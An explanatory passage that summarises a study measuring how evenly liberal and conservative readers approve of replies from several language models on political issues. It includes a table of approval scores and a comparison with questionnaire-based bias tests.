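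Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval of a reply, from 0 to 1, among people on each side of an issue. Stray and colleagues first discard any reply if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The most neutral of the remaining replies is the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, a reply that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

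| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, presenting both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, taking the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, taking the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |

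Default replies from four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, which is the direction questionnaires would predict. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, at 0.12, compared with 0.28 when it deliberately took the liberal side. The lean varied by issue, and most default replies on school vouchers and hate speech were more popular with conservatives. Grok 4.1 had almost no gap overall, but its replies were not very popular with either side and passed the first step on only 5% of the issues.

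The replies that presented both sides were the most neutral on 60% of the issues. Readers on each side approved of them only slightly less than of a reply that took their own side, with an average difference of less than 0.10. Abortion was an exception, where approval among conservatives was 0.26 lower. One participant, who rejected school vouchers outright, objected to the idea that there were two sides.

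Liberals and conservatives can approve equally of a reply that is wrong, and their ratings don't show which policies a model supports. Liberals may prefer a reply for its tone or its choice of examples even if it takes no position. A questionnaire separates a model's position from its tone and examples because each question covers one policy and the scoring records which side the model takes.

Both this study and Barmettler's Smartvote test included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Three models are too few to show whether those further left on a questionnaire also have larger approval gaps, and the two studies used issues from different countries. A direct test of prediction would need a few dozen models with clearly different scores, and ratings of their ordinary replies on the same issues as the questionnaire.
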